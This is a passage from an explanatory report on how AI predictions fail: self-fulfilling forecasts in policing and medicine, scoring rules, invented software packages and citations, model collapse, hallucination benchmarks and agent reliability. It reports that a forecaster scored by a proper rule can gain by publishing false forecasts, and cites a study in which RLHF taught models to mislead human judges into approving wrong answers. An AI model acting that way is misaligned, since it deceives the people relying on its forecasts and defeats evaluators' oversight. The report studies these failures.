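A forecast can also change which cases enter the data without changing their outcomes. A lender, for example, learns about repayment only from the people it approves. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes this kind of feedback from feedback through outcomes, as when a high interest rate causes a default.

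Predictive policing can have the second kind of feedback, because police discover more crime where they patrol more. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) used a mathematical model and simulations to show that software trained on crimes discovered by patrols can keep sending police to the same district, even if crime there is only slightly more common than elsewhere.

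Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 60% of visits to district A and 50% of visits to district B. Patrols in proportion to crime would be about 55% in A. The software starts with half the patrols in each district, then divides each month's patrols in proportion to the crimes discovered the month before. The ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B grows by a factor of 60/50 = 1.2 each month:

| Months | Patrols in A |
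|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 97% |

The software's forecast of where police will discover crime becomes more accurate over time, while its estimate of where crime occurs gets worse. Counting discoveries per visit would fix this, since the ratio would then remain at 60 to 50. The study's similar remedy gives less weight to crimes discovered in heavily patrolled districts. Crimes reported by residents also weaken the feedback, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. The study examined the mechanism in theory, so it can't show how strongly the feedback has affected any real city.

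### A medical model that looks better as patients die

If a forecast changes outcomes, its accuracy is a poor measure of whether it does any good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with radiotherapy for advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to the treatment.

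Suppose a hospital has 200 such patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones, and has always treated them all. With treatment, 60% of the slow group and 30% of the fast group survive for six months. The hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it trains a model to predict survival and reserves radiotherapy for those with the better forecast. The slow group keeps a treatment that does nothing for its survival, and the fast group loses one that worked:

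| | Everyone treated | Model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Deaths | 110 | 130 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Model's Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.185 |

Twenty more patients die, and both measures of accuracy improve because the deaths widen the gap between the groups, which makes it easier to tell survivors from non-survivors. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such harmful models can arise with ordinary treatment effects, and that the AUROC can rise by more than 0.1.

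A rising AUROC doesn't prove harm, however. What it means depends on who got the treatment before. For a treatment that helps every patient, their results imply the following:

| Patients treated before | Patients treated under the model | AUROC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Those with a good forecast | Rises | Harmful |
| Nobody | Those with a good forecast | Rises | Beneficial |
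| Everyone | Those with a bad forecast | Falls | Harmful |
| Nobody | Those with a bad forecast | Falls | Beneficial |

The last row describes most preventive medicine. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can follow up with them. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would return without follow-up, and follow-up reduces the number of high-risk patients who return to 15. Total returns fall by half, from 50 to 25, but the AUROC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would withdraw it.

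Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could change how people read results like the AUROC of only 0.63 that Epic's sepsis model had in Michigan. It could explain part of that result only if staff acted on the scores and prevented some cases of sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance.

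### Why perfect calibration can mean that nothing changed

A calibration check would at first detect the radiotherapy model's error, because the model predicts 30% survival for patients of whom only 10% now survive. If the hospital then retrains the model, it will predict 10% for fast-growing tumours and 60% for slow-growing ones, so doctors will keep treating the same patients and the same shares will survive. The retrained model will be calibrated on both its training data and the data that result from its use, but the 20 extra deaths will continue.

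This illustrates a theorem that van Amsterdam and colleagues proved for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and an old policy that treated either everyone or nobody. Under the new policy, doctors treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold. If the model was calibrated before deployment, its forecast for each group equals that group's survival under the old policy. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same forecast also equals the group's survival under the new policy. Survival must then be the same under both policies, so either the group's treatment did not change or the change did not affect survival.

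The paper concludes that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem covers only the predicted outcome. If radiotherapy had not helped patients with fast-growing tumours either, withholding it would have spared them the side effects, as the hospital intended, without changing their survival.

The theorem can also fail when a model uses more features. Suppose every patient with a 30% forecast of survival loses a treatment, which raises the chance of survival to 40% for half of them and lowers it to 20% for the rest. On average 30% still survive, so the model remains calibrated even though deployment changed each patient's chance.

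### Forecasts that no test can tell from reality

Outcome indistinguishability is a stricter standard than calibration. It compares two lists of people's features, forecasts and outcomes. The first list contains the real outcomes. In the second, a computer generates each outcome at random with the forecast as its probability, so a person with a 30% forecast has a 30% chance of a "yes". The forecasts meet the standard if no test in some chosen collection gives noticeably different results on the two lists. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is equivalent to calibration within every group that the tests can pick out.

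Perdomo's result on calibrated random forecasters also covers this stricter standard, so a learner can meet it even when forecasts influence outcomes. The remaining discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed cases, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many cases.

But forecasts can pass these tests and still be bad. The radiotherapy model passes all of them after retraining, because a patient with a fast-growing tumour now has a 10% chance of surviving. The data don't show that the same patient would have had a 30% chance with treatment. Perdomo's forecaster that stays near 50% is bad in a narrower sense, because its squared error is high but need not harm anyone.

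A developer can instead use a loss function that rewards good outcomes, as in the earlier graduation example, but this can lead to dishonest forecasts. In the hospital example, a model that predicted 100% survival for everyone would get everyone treated and prevent the 20 extra deaths, but its forecasts would be false.

### Why proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

A developer who wants honest forecasts normally uses a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. But these rules are guaranteed to reward honesty only when the forecaster can't affect the event. A forecaster who can affect it may get a better score by making the event more predictable.

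Suppose an analyst publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and a higher figure leads more customers to withdraw their money. For a fairly strong bank, the chance of failure is 20% plus half the published figure. For a weaker one, it is 30% plus half the published figure. The honest forecasts, which match the chances they produce, are 40% and 60%:

| Published forecast | Strong bank: chance of failure | Brier score | Weak bank: chance of failure | Brier score |
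|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 30% | 0.30 |
| The honest figure | 40% | 0.24 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 | 80% | 0.20 |

An analyst who wants the best score should announce that the strong bank is completely safe and that the weak one is certain to fail. Both statements are false, and the second raises the weak bank's chance of failure from 60% to 80%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once it is published. In the paper's simulations, the difference was often more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to an honest one. The paper also proves that this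 is impossible in general for events with three or more possible outcomes.

Ordinary retraining avoids this incentive because it treats the latest outcomes as fixed. For the strong bank, it would approach the honest forecast of 40%. Publishing that forecast may still be harmful, because it doubles the bank's risk compared with publishing 0%.

### Trials, conditional forecasts and withheld forecasts

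The most direct way to learn whether a model helps is to randomise who gets to use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which only some doctors have access to the model. Randomising individual patients would work less well, because a doctor who saw forecasts for some patients might start treating the others differently too. In the radiotherapy example, survival in the trial would be 45% without the model and 35% with it, regardless of the model's AUROC.

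Such a trial can be slow and expensive. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 370 patients in each arm, and more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. A major update to the model might require another trial. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other changes during the same period can distort the result.

A trial shows whether a model caused harm, but it doesn't produce a better model. For that, the model could predict what would happen under each possible action:

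| Tumour growth | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Fast | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

Doctors would then see that they should treat the patients with the worse prognosis. These forecasts would also remain correct if the hospital changed its policy, as long as the treatment worked as before.

A hospital that has treated everyone has no records of untreated patients, so the figures for survival without radiotherapy must come from a trial or from assumptions. If doctors treated only some patients, they probably had reasons for their choices, and the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show. Such forecasts are also hard to score, because each patient's outcome is known only for the treatment they received. A forecaster who wanted doctors to choose radiotherapy could understate survival without it, and nobody would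 find out unless doctors sometimes chose at random.

Withholding a forecast removes its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey credits Grunberg and Modigliani with the distinction between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public ones. A hospital can run a new model in the background, hide its forecasts from doctors and compare them with what happens. This tests accuracy fairly, and proper scoring rules reward honesty again. But patients don't benefit from the forecasts, and the hospital doesn't learn how doctors would use them.

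A compromise is to withhold a random share of the forecasts and score only those. If the forecaster cannot tell which ones will be withheld, the best strategy is to state the chance of each event if nobody sees the forecast. For the strong bank, that might be 20%. But publishing 20% would raise the chance of failure to 30%, and the public wants to know the chance after publication. For hospital readmissions, the chance without publication is the useful one, because staff deciding whom to follow up need to know each patient's risk without the follow-up. However, withholding forecasts leaves some high-risk patients without follow-up, which becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that follow-up works.

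## How the four failures differ and how one causes another

When a model doesn't know a lighthouse's date, withholding the answer spares the user a guess. When a hospital withholds a readmission forecast, a high-risk patient may miss a follow-up. The same remedy can help with one failure and do harm in another, which is a reason to doubt that all four are the same problem. The table compares them:

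| Failure | Assumption that breaks | What moves | Does more data help? | Does abstaining help? | Who can detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | The model can express ignorance | Nothing | Yes, if it contains the missing fact | Yes | Anyone who can look up the answer, and sometimes the model |
| Distribution shift | New cases resemble the training cases | The world | Yes, if it comes from the new conditions | Yes, if the model can recognise unfamiliar cases | The developer, once the true outcomes are known |
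| Manipulation by users | Nobody picks inputs to suit or defeat the model | A person | Partly, because people adapt again to the retrained model | Rarely, because the input can also raise the model's confidence | The person doing it, or a developer who tests how people respond |
| Performative prediction | The outcome ignores the prediction | The outcome | Only if it shows what happens under other predictions | It removes the prediction's influence, good or bad | Someone who can run a trial |

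The additional data needed differs from row to row. To prevent a fabrication, the model needs the missing fact. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, a 2026 comparison of eight models, found that retrieving information before answering cut the share of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%. For the radiotherapy model, another million records of treated patients would not show how untreated patients fare.

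### The case for one problem

The strongest evidence for unity is mathematical. Strategic classification is, as mentioned earlier, a special case of performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues showed this by writing the applicants' behaviour as a distribution map D(θ):

1. Draw a person with features x and outcome y from the population as it was before the model.
2. Replace x with the x′ that gives the highest value of u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), where u is the person's benefit under model θ and c is the cost of the change.
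3. Record x′ together with the original outcome y.

In the earlier lending example, if the lender sets the line at 600, an applicant with 560 points appears in the data with 600. If the line is at 650, the same applicant can't reach it and appears with 560. The data therefore depend on the line, which is all that a distribution map requires. The performatively optimal line is, by definition, the one that is best for the lender after accounting for everyone's response.

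Results about retraining therefore carry over to applicants who change their data. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants lose (x′ − x)²/(2ε) in utility when they change a feature from x to x′. An applicant's best response is to lower each feature by ε times the weight that the model gives it as a sign of default. If ε is 2 and the weight on open credit lines rises from 0.5 to 1, applicants close two lines instead of one. So ε measures both how strong the feedback is and how easily applicants can change their features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change and diverged when they were easy to change.

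Performative prediction is a kind of distribution shift that deployment causes. Perdomo and colleagues use the term "concept drift" for the more general phenomenon of data changing over time for any reason.

Kehrenberg and colleagues extend the framework to adversarial attacks. An attacker looks for the smallest change δ that alters the model's answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to h(x + δ) ≠ h(x)

Here h(x) is the model's answer to input x. The best δ depends on the model, so different models receive different distributions of attacked inputs. Adversarial training, a standard defence, trains the model on attacked versions of its examples. In this framework, it is a form of retraining on data whose distribution depends on the model.

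But Kehrenberg and colleagues also concede that the definition is broad enough to cover problems its methods should not be used to solve. They would prefer an election forecast that is simple enough to audit and not designed to manipulate voters, even though one that modelled voters' reactions might be more accurate.

### The case against

Fabrication is different because it can happen without a distribution shift. Under the theorem about birthdays, the model gets some questions wrong even though they come from the same distribution as the training text. Nobody has manipulated the question, and the answer doesn't change anyone's birthday. Perdomo and colleagues point out that when the distribution map gives the same data for every model, the stable and optimal models both reduce to the solution of ordinary supervised learning. Describing fabrication in their framework therefore adds nothing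 to the ordinary supervised learning description.

The same formulas describe applicants and attackers, but the two want different things. An applicant wants approval, which may be the right decision. The applicant who raised a score from 610 to 650 got a loan that the lender wanted to make. A lender can also design its rule so that the easiest way to gain approval is to pay off debt. An attacker wants the model to be wrong, so no rule can serve both the attacker and the model's owner.

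The defences differ too. Raising the approval cutoff by 50 points works because each point takes the applicant some effort or money, whereas an attacker can change every pixel by 0.001 with almost no effort. Randomized smoothing protects against such tiny changes, but it would do little against a large one, such as an applicant moving a whole debt onto a relative's card. Drivers are easier to deal with than applicants or attackers because no driver is trying to make the forecast fail. A navigation app could therefore offer several routes and let drivers choose at random, as Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest.

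Shift, manipulation and performative prediction share mathematics that helps answer questions such as whether retraining will converge. This mathematics describes how the data depend on the model, but the choice of remedy also depends on why the data change and who gains. The failures are better understood as separate faults, any of which can cause another.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. A model that writes code may recommend a package that doesn't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this happens. They gave 16 models programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and tasks based on popular packages, and the models wrote 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They then checked the package names against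 the registries' lists.

Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were invented, including 205,474 different ones. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. These are minimum figures, because an invented name that someone had already registered would have counted as real.

Distribution shift made the problem worse. All 16 models invented more Python packages when asked about topics that had become popular in the past year, which their training text was less likely to cover.

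Many of the invented names also recurred. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. A check for agreement among answers would miss the names that recurred consistently. Yet when asked directly, three of the four models tested could distinguish their own invented names from real ones with more than 75% accuracy, so they had some of the information needed to abstain.

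Checking the registry exposes an invented package name only while no one has registered it. An attacker can register the name and publish harmful code under it, which then reaches programmers who follow the model's advice. The fabrication has made the manipulation possible, and it has also come true in a narrow sense, because the package now exists. Spracklen and colleagues therefore warn that a package's presence in a registry does not show that it is safe.

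In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test with the same questions and five newer models. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. Within roughly six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 different invented names (about 1%), at least one of them with malware. Most of the other registrations have no known purpose, and researchers and defenders also reserve such names. The risk is therefore real, but nobody had registered most of the invented names in that time.

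### Invented references in research papers

Invented references can spread without an attacker. They have appeared in court filings, but research papers are easier to study because databases list most of the works they cite. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, which publish work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

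Some real references match no database entry, for example because of unusual formatting. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for social science and law. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

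Maxim Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fake citations in another audit of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet*. They counted 4,046 in papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit used AI to separate fabrications from formatting errors, and it may have counted only clear cases. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured could include other errors that became more common over the same period. The true number is uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

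*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a smaller study, avoided the uncertainty of automated counts by checking suspicious references in computing-education papers by hand. It confirmed that 30 references in 14 papers were invented. At one conference, invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Models seem especially likely to get recent work wrong. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the rate of invented citations rose from 28% for publications from 2000 to 99% for those from 2025. A likely reason is that the newest papers are rare in the training text or missing from it.

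Journal review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85% of the invented references remained. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

Authors may copy references from published papers. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles in Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear in the reference lists of other papers. A reader who searches for such a title may take the entry as confirmation that the work exists, much as registering an invented package's name makes the package look real.

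The next model may also train on these papers. If the same false title appears several times in its training data, the model could learn it as a fact. It would then be repeating a popular misconception instead of guessing, and its answers to the same question would agree. Zhao and colleagues warn of this loop but do not show that any model has learned an invented reference this way.

### Models trained on the output of models

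Model-written text can also distort later models even when none of it is false. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on the previous model's output. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output may bear little resemblance to the original data. The researchers called this model collapse.

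When each model trains on the previous model's output, chance alone can remove a rare topic from the data. Suppose one in 1,000 training examples mentions a rare disease, and each model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly when it writes 1,000 examples for the next. The chance that none of the new examples mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and if that happens, no later model can learn about it. The chance that the disease has disappeared from the data rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A disease mentioned in 100 of the 1,000 examples would almost certainly still appear after ten generations.

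Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on a small language model using text from Wikipedia. Each generation of the model trained on text the previous one wrote. When none of the original text was included, later generations predicted real Wikipedia text less well. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can prevent collapse by keeping the original data and adding model output to it. In the example, the original mention of the disease would stay in the training set, so its share could shrink but never reach zero. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2024 paper's conclusion that accumulating data "avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it".

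The dispute is partly about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because they counted only error that grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round. They still consider the loss of rare cases a serious threat.

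Later work has not settled on a definition of model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge a single sequence of models, because training many sequences of large models and averaging the results is impractical. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This result is compatible with the claim that keeping the original data prevents a decline, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

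Researchers agree more about the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical to keeping them stable. New text from the web is harder to handle because developers often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the text or has labels for it. An archive from before ChatGPT preserves the rare facts that people had recorded by then, but it has no reports of a disease that doctors first describe in 2026, and the few genuine reports will arrive mixed with text that models wrote.

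## Whether the problem grows as models become more capable

Better models should make fewer mistakes, yet some people argue that uncertainty failures become a bigger problem as models improve. The argument is about errors that nobody catches:

unnoticed errors = answers × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers that nobody notices

A better model can raise this total if people use it more or check it less. The argument has four premises:

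1. The share of answers that are wrong is not falling.
2. People use models more and more.
3. The errors that remain are harder to notice.
4. Models increasingly act on their own answers, without a person in between.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Whether errors are falling depends partly on how one counts them. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A language model marks each response as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining to answer doesn't lower it.

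The test also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported in April that the model got 57% of the questions right, more than any other, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. Both are possible because the hallucination rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 missed 43, answering about 37 of them wrongly and abstaining or being partly right on the other 6. Its net score was therefore 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the leaderboard.

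If a is the share of right answers and h the hallucination rate, the net score is a − h(1 − a). Any two of these figures give the third, so the published numbers are enough to work out how each model's responses divide:

| Model, 2026 | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
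| Gemini 3.1 Pro, April | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received an answer. By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally trustworthy, although their hallucination rates were 14 percentage points apart.

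The hallucination rate can rise while errors fall. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 40 wrong and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 67% (40 of the 60 it didn't get right). Its successor gets 70 right and 24 wrong and abstains on 6. The successor makes far fewer errors, but its rate is 80%, because it learned the answers to many questions on which the older model abstained. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at one point had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

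### Whether errors per answer are falling

When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test came out in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. By April 2026, the best score on the test's leaderboard was 33. By November 2026 it was 54, on a newer version of the test.

More knowledge explains only part of this. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered about 55% of the questions correctly, but The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 39 to 22 per 100 questions, mostly because the newer model abstained more often.

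Gemini 4 Carbon went much further, with about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a lower hallucination rate than the table does. However, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page for early November lists Carbon at 11% and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, so Voss may have confused the two models.

The April and November rows come from different versions of the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the newer version has 3,000 questions and leaves out questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Most models score lower on the newer version, so the change of questions probably doesn't explain Carbon's improvement.

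*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is one of two older results usually cited as evidence that errors grow with capability. It compared earlier and later models from three families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The later models answered more questions correctly but avoided far fewer, so wrong answers often replaced abstentions. They still made mistakes on some tasks that people find easy.

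Then, in April 2025, OpenAI's system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave these results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1, the predecessor | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI's explanation for o3 was that it made more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones.

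Later models have not always followed this pattern. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini. But GPT-5.5, released eight months after GPT-5, guesses at nearly everything. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gives almost five times as many wrong answers.

The best models now make far fewer errors, at least on questions like these, which they answer from memory, so the premise that errors are not falling has weak support. The evidence does support the narrower claim that knowledge and willingness to abstain are separate traits, and that a developer can improve one without the other.

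Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, now gives developers some reason both to raise accuracy and to reduce hallucination. It gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination (1 minus the rate) a weight of 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, one more right answer in place of an abstention adds about 8.7 units to the index, and one more wrong answer removes about 12.1. An extra answer therefore raises the index on average only if it is at least 58% likely to be right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, except that the questions don't state the threshold. It is not known whether the index has changed how companies train their models.

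### Growth in use

There is strong evidence that use is growing. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, roughly twice the share in 2023.

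Growth on this scale can outweigh a large improvement in accuracy. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Gemini 4 Carbon would cut the share of wrong answers from 39% to 7%, a factor of a little over five. If people then asked eight times as many questions, the total number of wrong answers would still rise by about half. If only one in 1,000 of those 18 billion weekly messages had led to an unnoticed error, there would have been 18 million such errors a week.

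The total number of errors may not be the right thing to worry about, though, because more use also produces more right answers. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer should care about the error rate. The total matters more to institutions that have to find and remove the errors, such as courts and scientific journals.

The most quoted count comes from court cases. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Voss describes the 1,598 cases as American, but the total may be international, because the best-known tracker, kept by legal researcher Damien Charlotin, covers courts around the world.

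The rise doesn't show that models fabricate citations more often. The count is cumulative, so it can only go up, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases. Above all, nobody publishes the number of AI-assisted filings, so the rate of cases per filing is unknown. If lawyers had used AI in 1 million filings before June 2025 and in 10 million over the following year, the rate would have fallen from 2 cases per 10,000 filings to 1.4, even though there were 200 cases in the first period and 1,400 in the second. The tracker does show that people keep submitting fabrications without checking them, years after the first well-publicised fines.

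### Whether people notice confident errors

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge models' answers. The participants accepted wrong answers as right roughly 10% to 40% of the time, on easy questions as well as hard ones.

Part of the reason is that people take style as a sign of accuracy. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants answers and explanations from models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra length didn't improve accuracy or help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved.

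In an experiment for *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search system. When the system's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still didn't catch every error.

None of these comparisons tests whether better-trained models produce errors that are harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

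Tools also change the mix of errors. On HalluHard, web search removed most of GPT-5.2-thinking's bad references to research papers, but hardly any of the cases where it cited a real source that didn't support its claim. Those cases are harder to catch because the reader has to read the paper, while one search can show that a paper doesn't exist.

Rare errors are also tedious to look for. If 39% of answers are wrong, a reader checking every answer finds an error about every two or three answers. At 7%, the reader finds one about every 14, and many people will have stopped checking by then. In a pilot at NYU Langone, residents edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones. This may be an example, though the pilot did not vary the error rate.

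The premise has moderate support. Fluent, long and confident answers raise trust beyond what accuracy justifies, but most of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and only one of those described here isolates the effect of training. Even if the premise holds, more errors won't necessarily go unnoticed. Suppose wrong answers fall from 39 to 7 in 100, and readers go from noticing 60% of them to noticing only 20%. The number of unnoticed errors per 100 answers still falls, from about 16 to about 6. The total would rise only if people used the models enough more to offset that drop.

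### Agents and reliability

When a chatbot invents a package name, the programmer can look it up before installing anything. An agent that installs the package itself removes that check. Similarly, when an agent sends an email or changes a customer's record, its errors have consequences before anyone reviews them.

Developers are building and testing models for this kind of work. In April 2026, three of the ten tests in the Intelligence Index had a model carry out tasks with tools. In the current version, five of the nine do, and those five make up 60% of the score. The change reflects what companies want to measure and is only indirect evidence of how many agents work unsupervised.

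An agent's average success rate says little about how far to rely on it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four other questions from the engineering of safety-critical systems:

- **Consistency:** does the agent do the same thing when it repeats the same task?
- **Robustness:** does it still succeed after small changes to the instructions or the tools?
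- **Predictability:** does its confidence show when it will fail?
- **Safety:** how bad are its failures when they happen?

One study applied twelve measures of reliability to 14 models on two benchmarks. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable. Two agents with the same accuracy can pose very different risks. If each completes 90% of its tasks, one might always fail on the same tenth, which a company could learn to assign to people, while the other might fail on any task one time in ten.

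The paper came out in February 2026, before models such as GPT-6 Astra, so its finding may no longer hold. A more recent result is mixed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 50 of the 80 questions (62.5%) in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts. The test covers data analysis with spreadsheets and reports. The model failed between one and five times on each of the other 30 questions, so its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%. If every attempt at every question had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 91%, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. The top models on *Humanity's First Exam* showed the same kind of gap between average accuracy and consistency across attempts, on much easier questions.

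Long tasks can magnify small error rates. If an agent has to get 20 steps right and each has an independent 99% chance of success, it finishes without an error 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. Real agents often do better than these figures because they can run tests, notice error messages and try again. But this works only for errors that produce some sign of failure, and copying the wrong figure from the right spreadsheet usually produces none.

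Agents also need a way to abstain. In one of Artificial Analysis' tests of office work, the agent can call a tool to give up on the task and state a reason, such as a missing file. Another test, of office software, gives a task zero if the agent breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, however much of the work it completed. Such rules penalise the most harmful failures in a way that plain accuracy does not.

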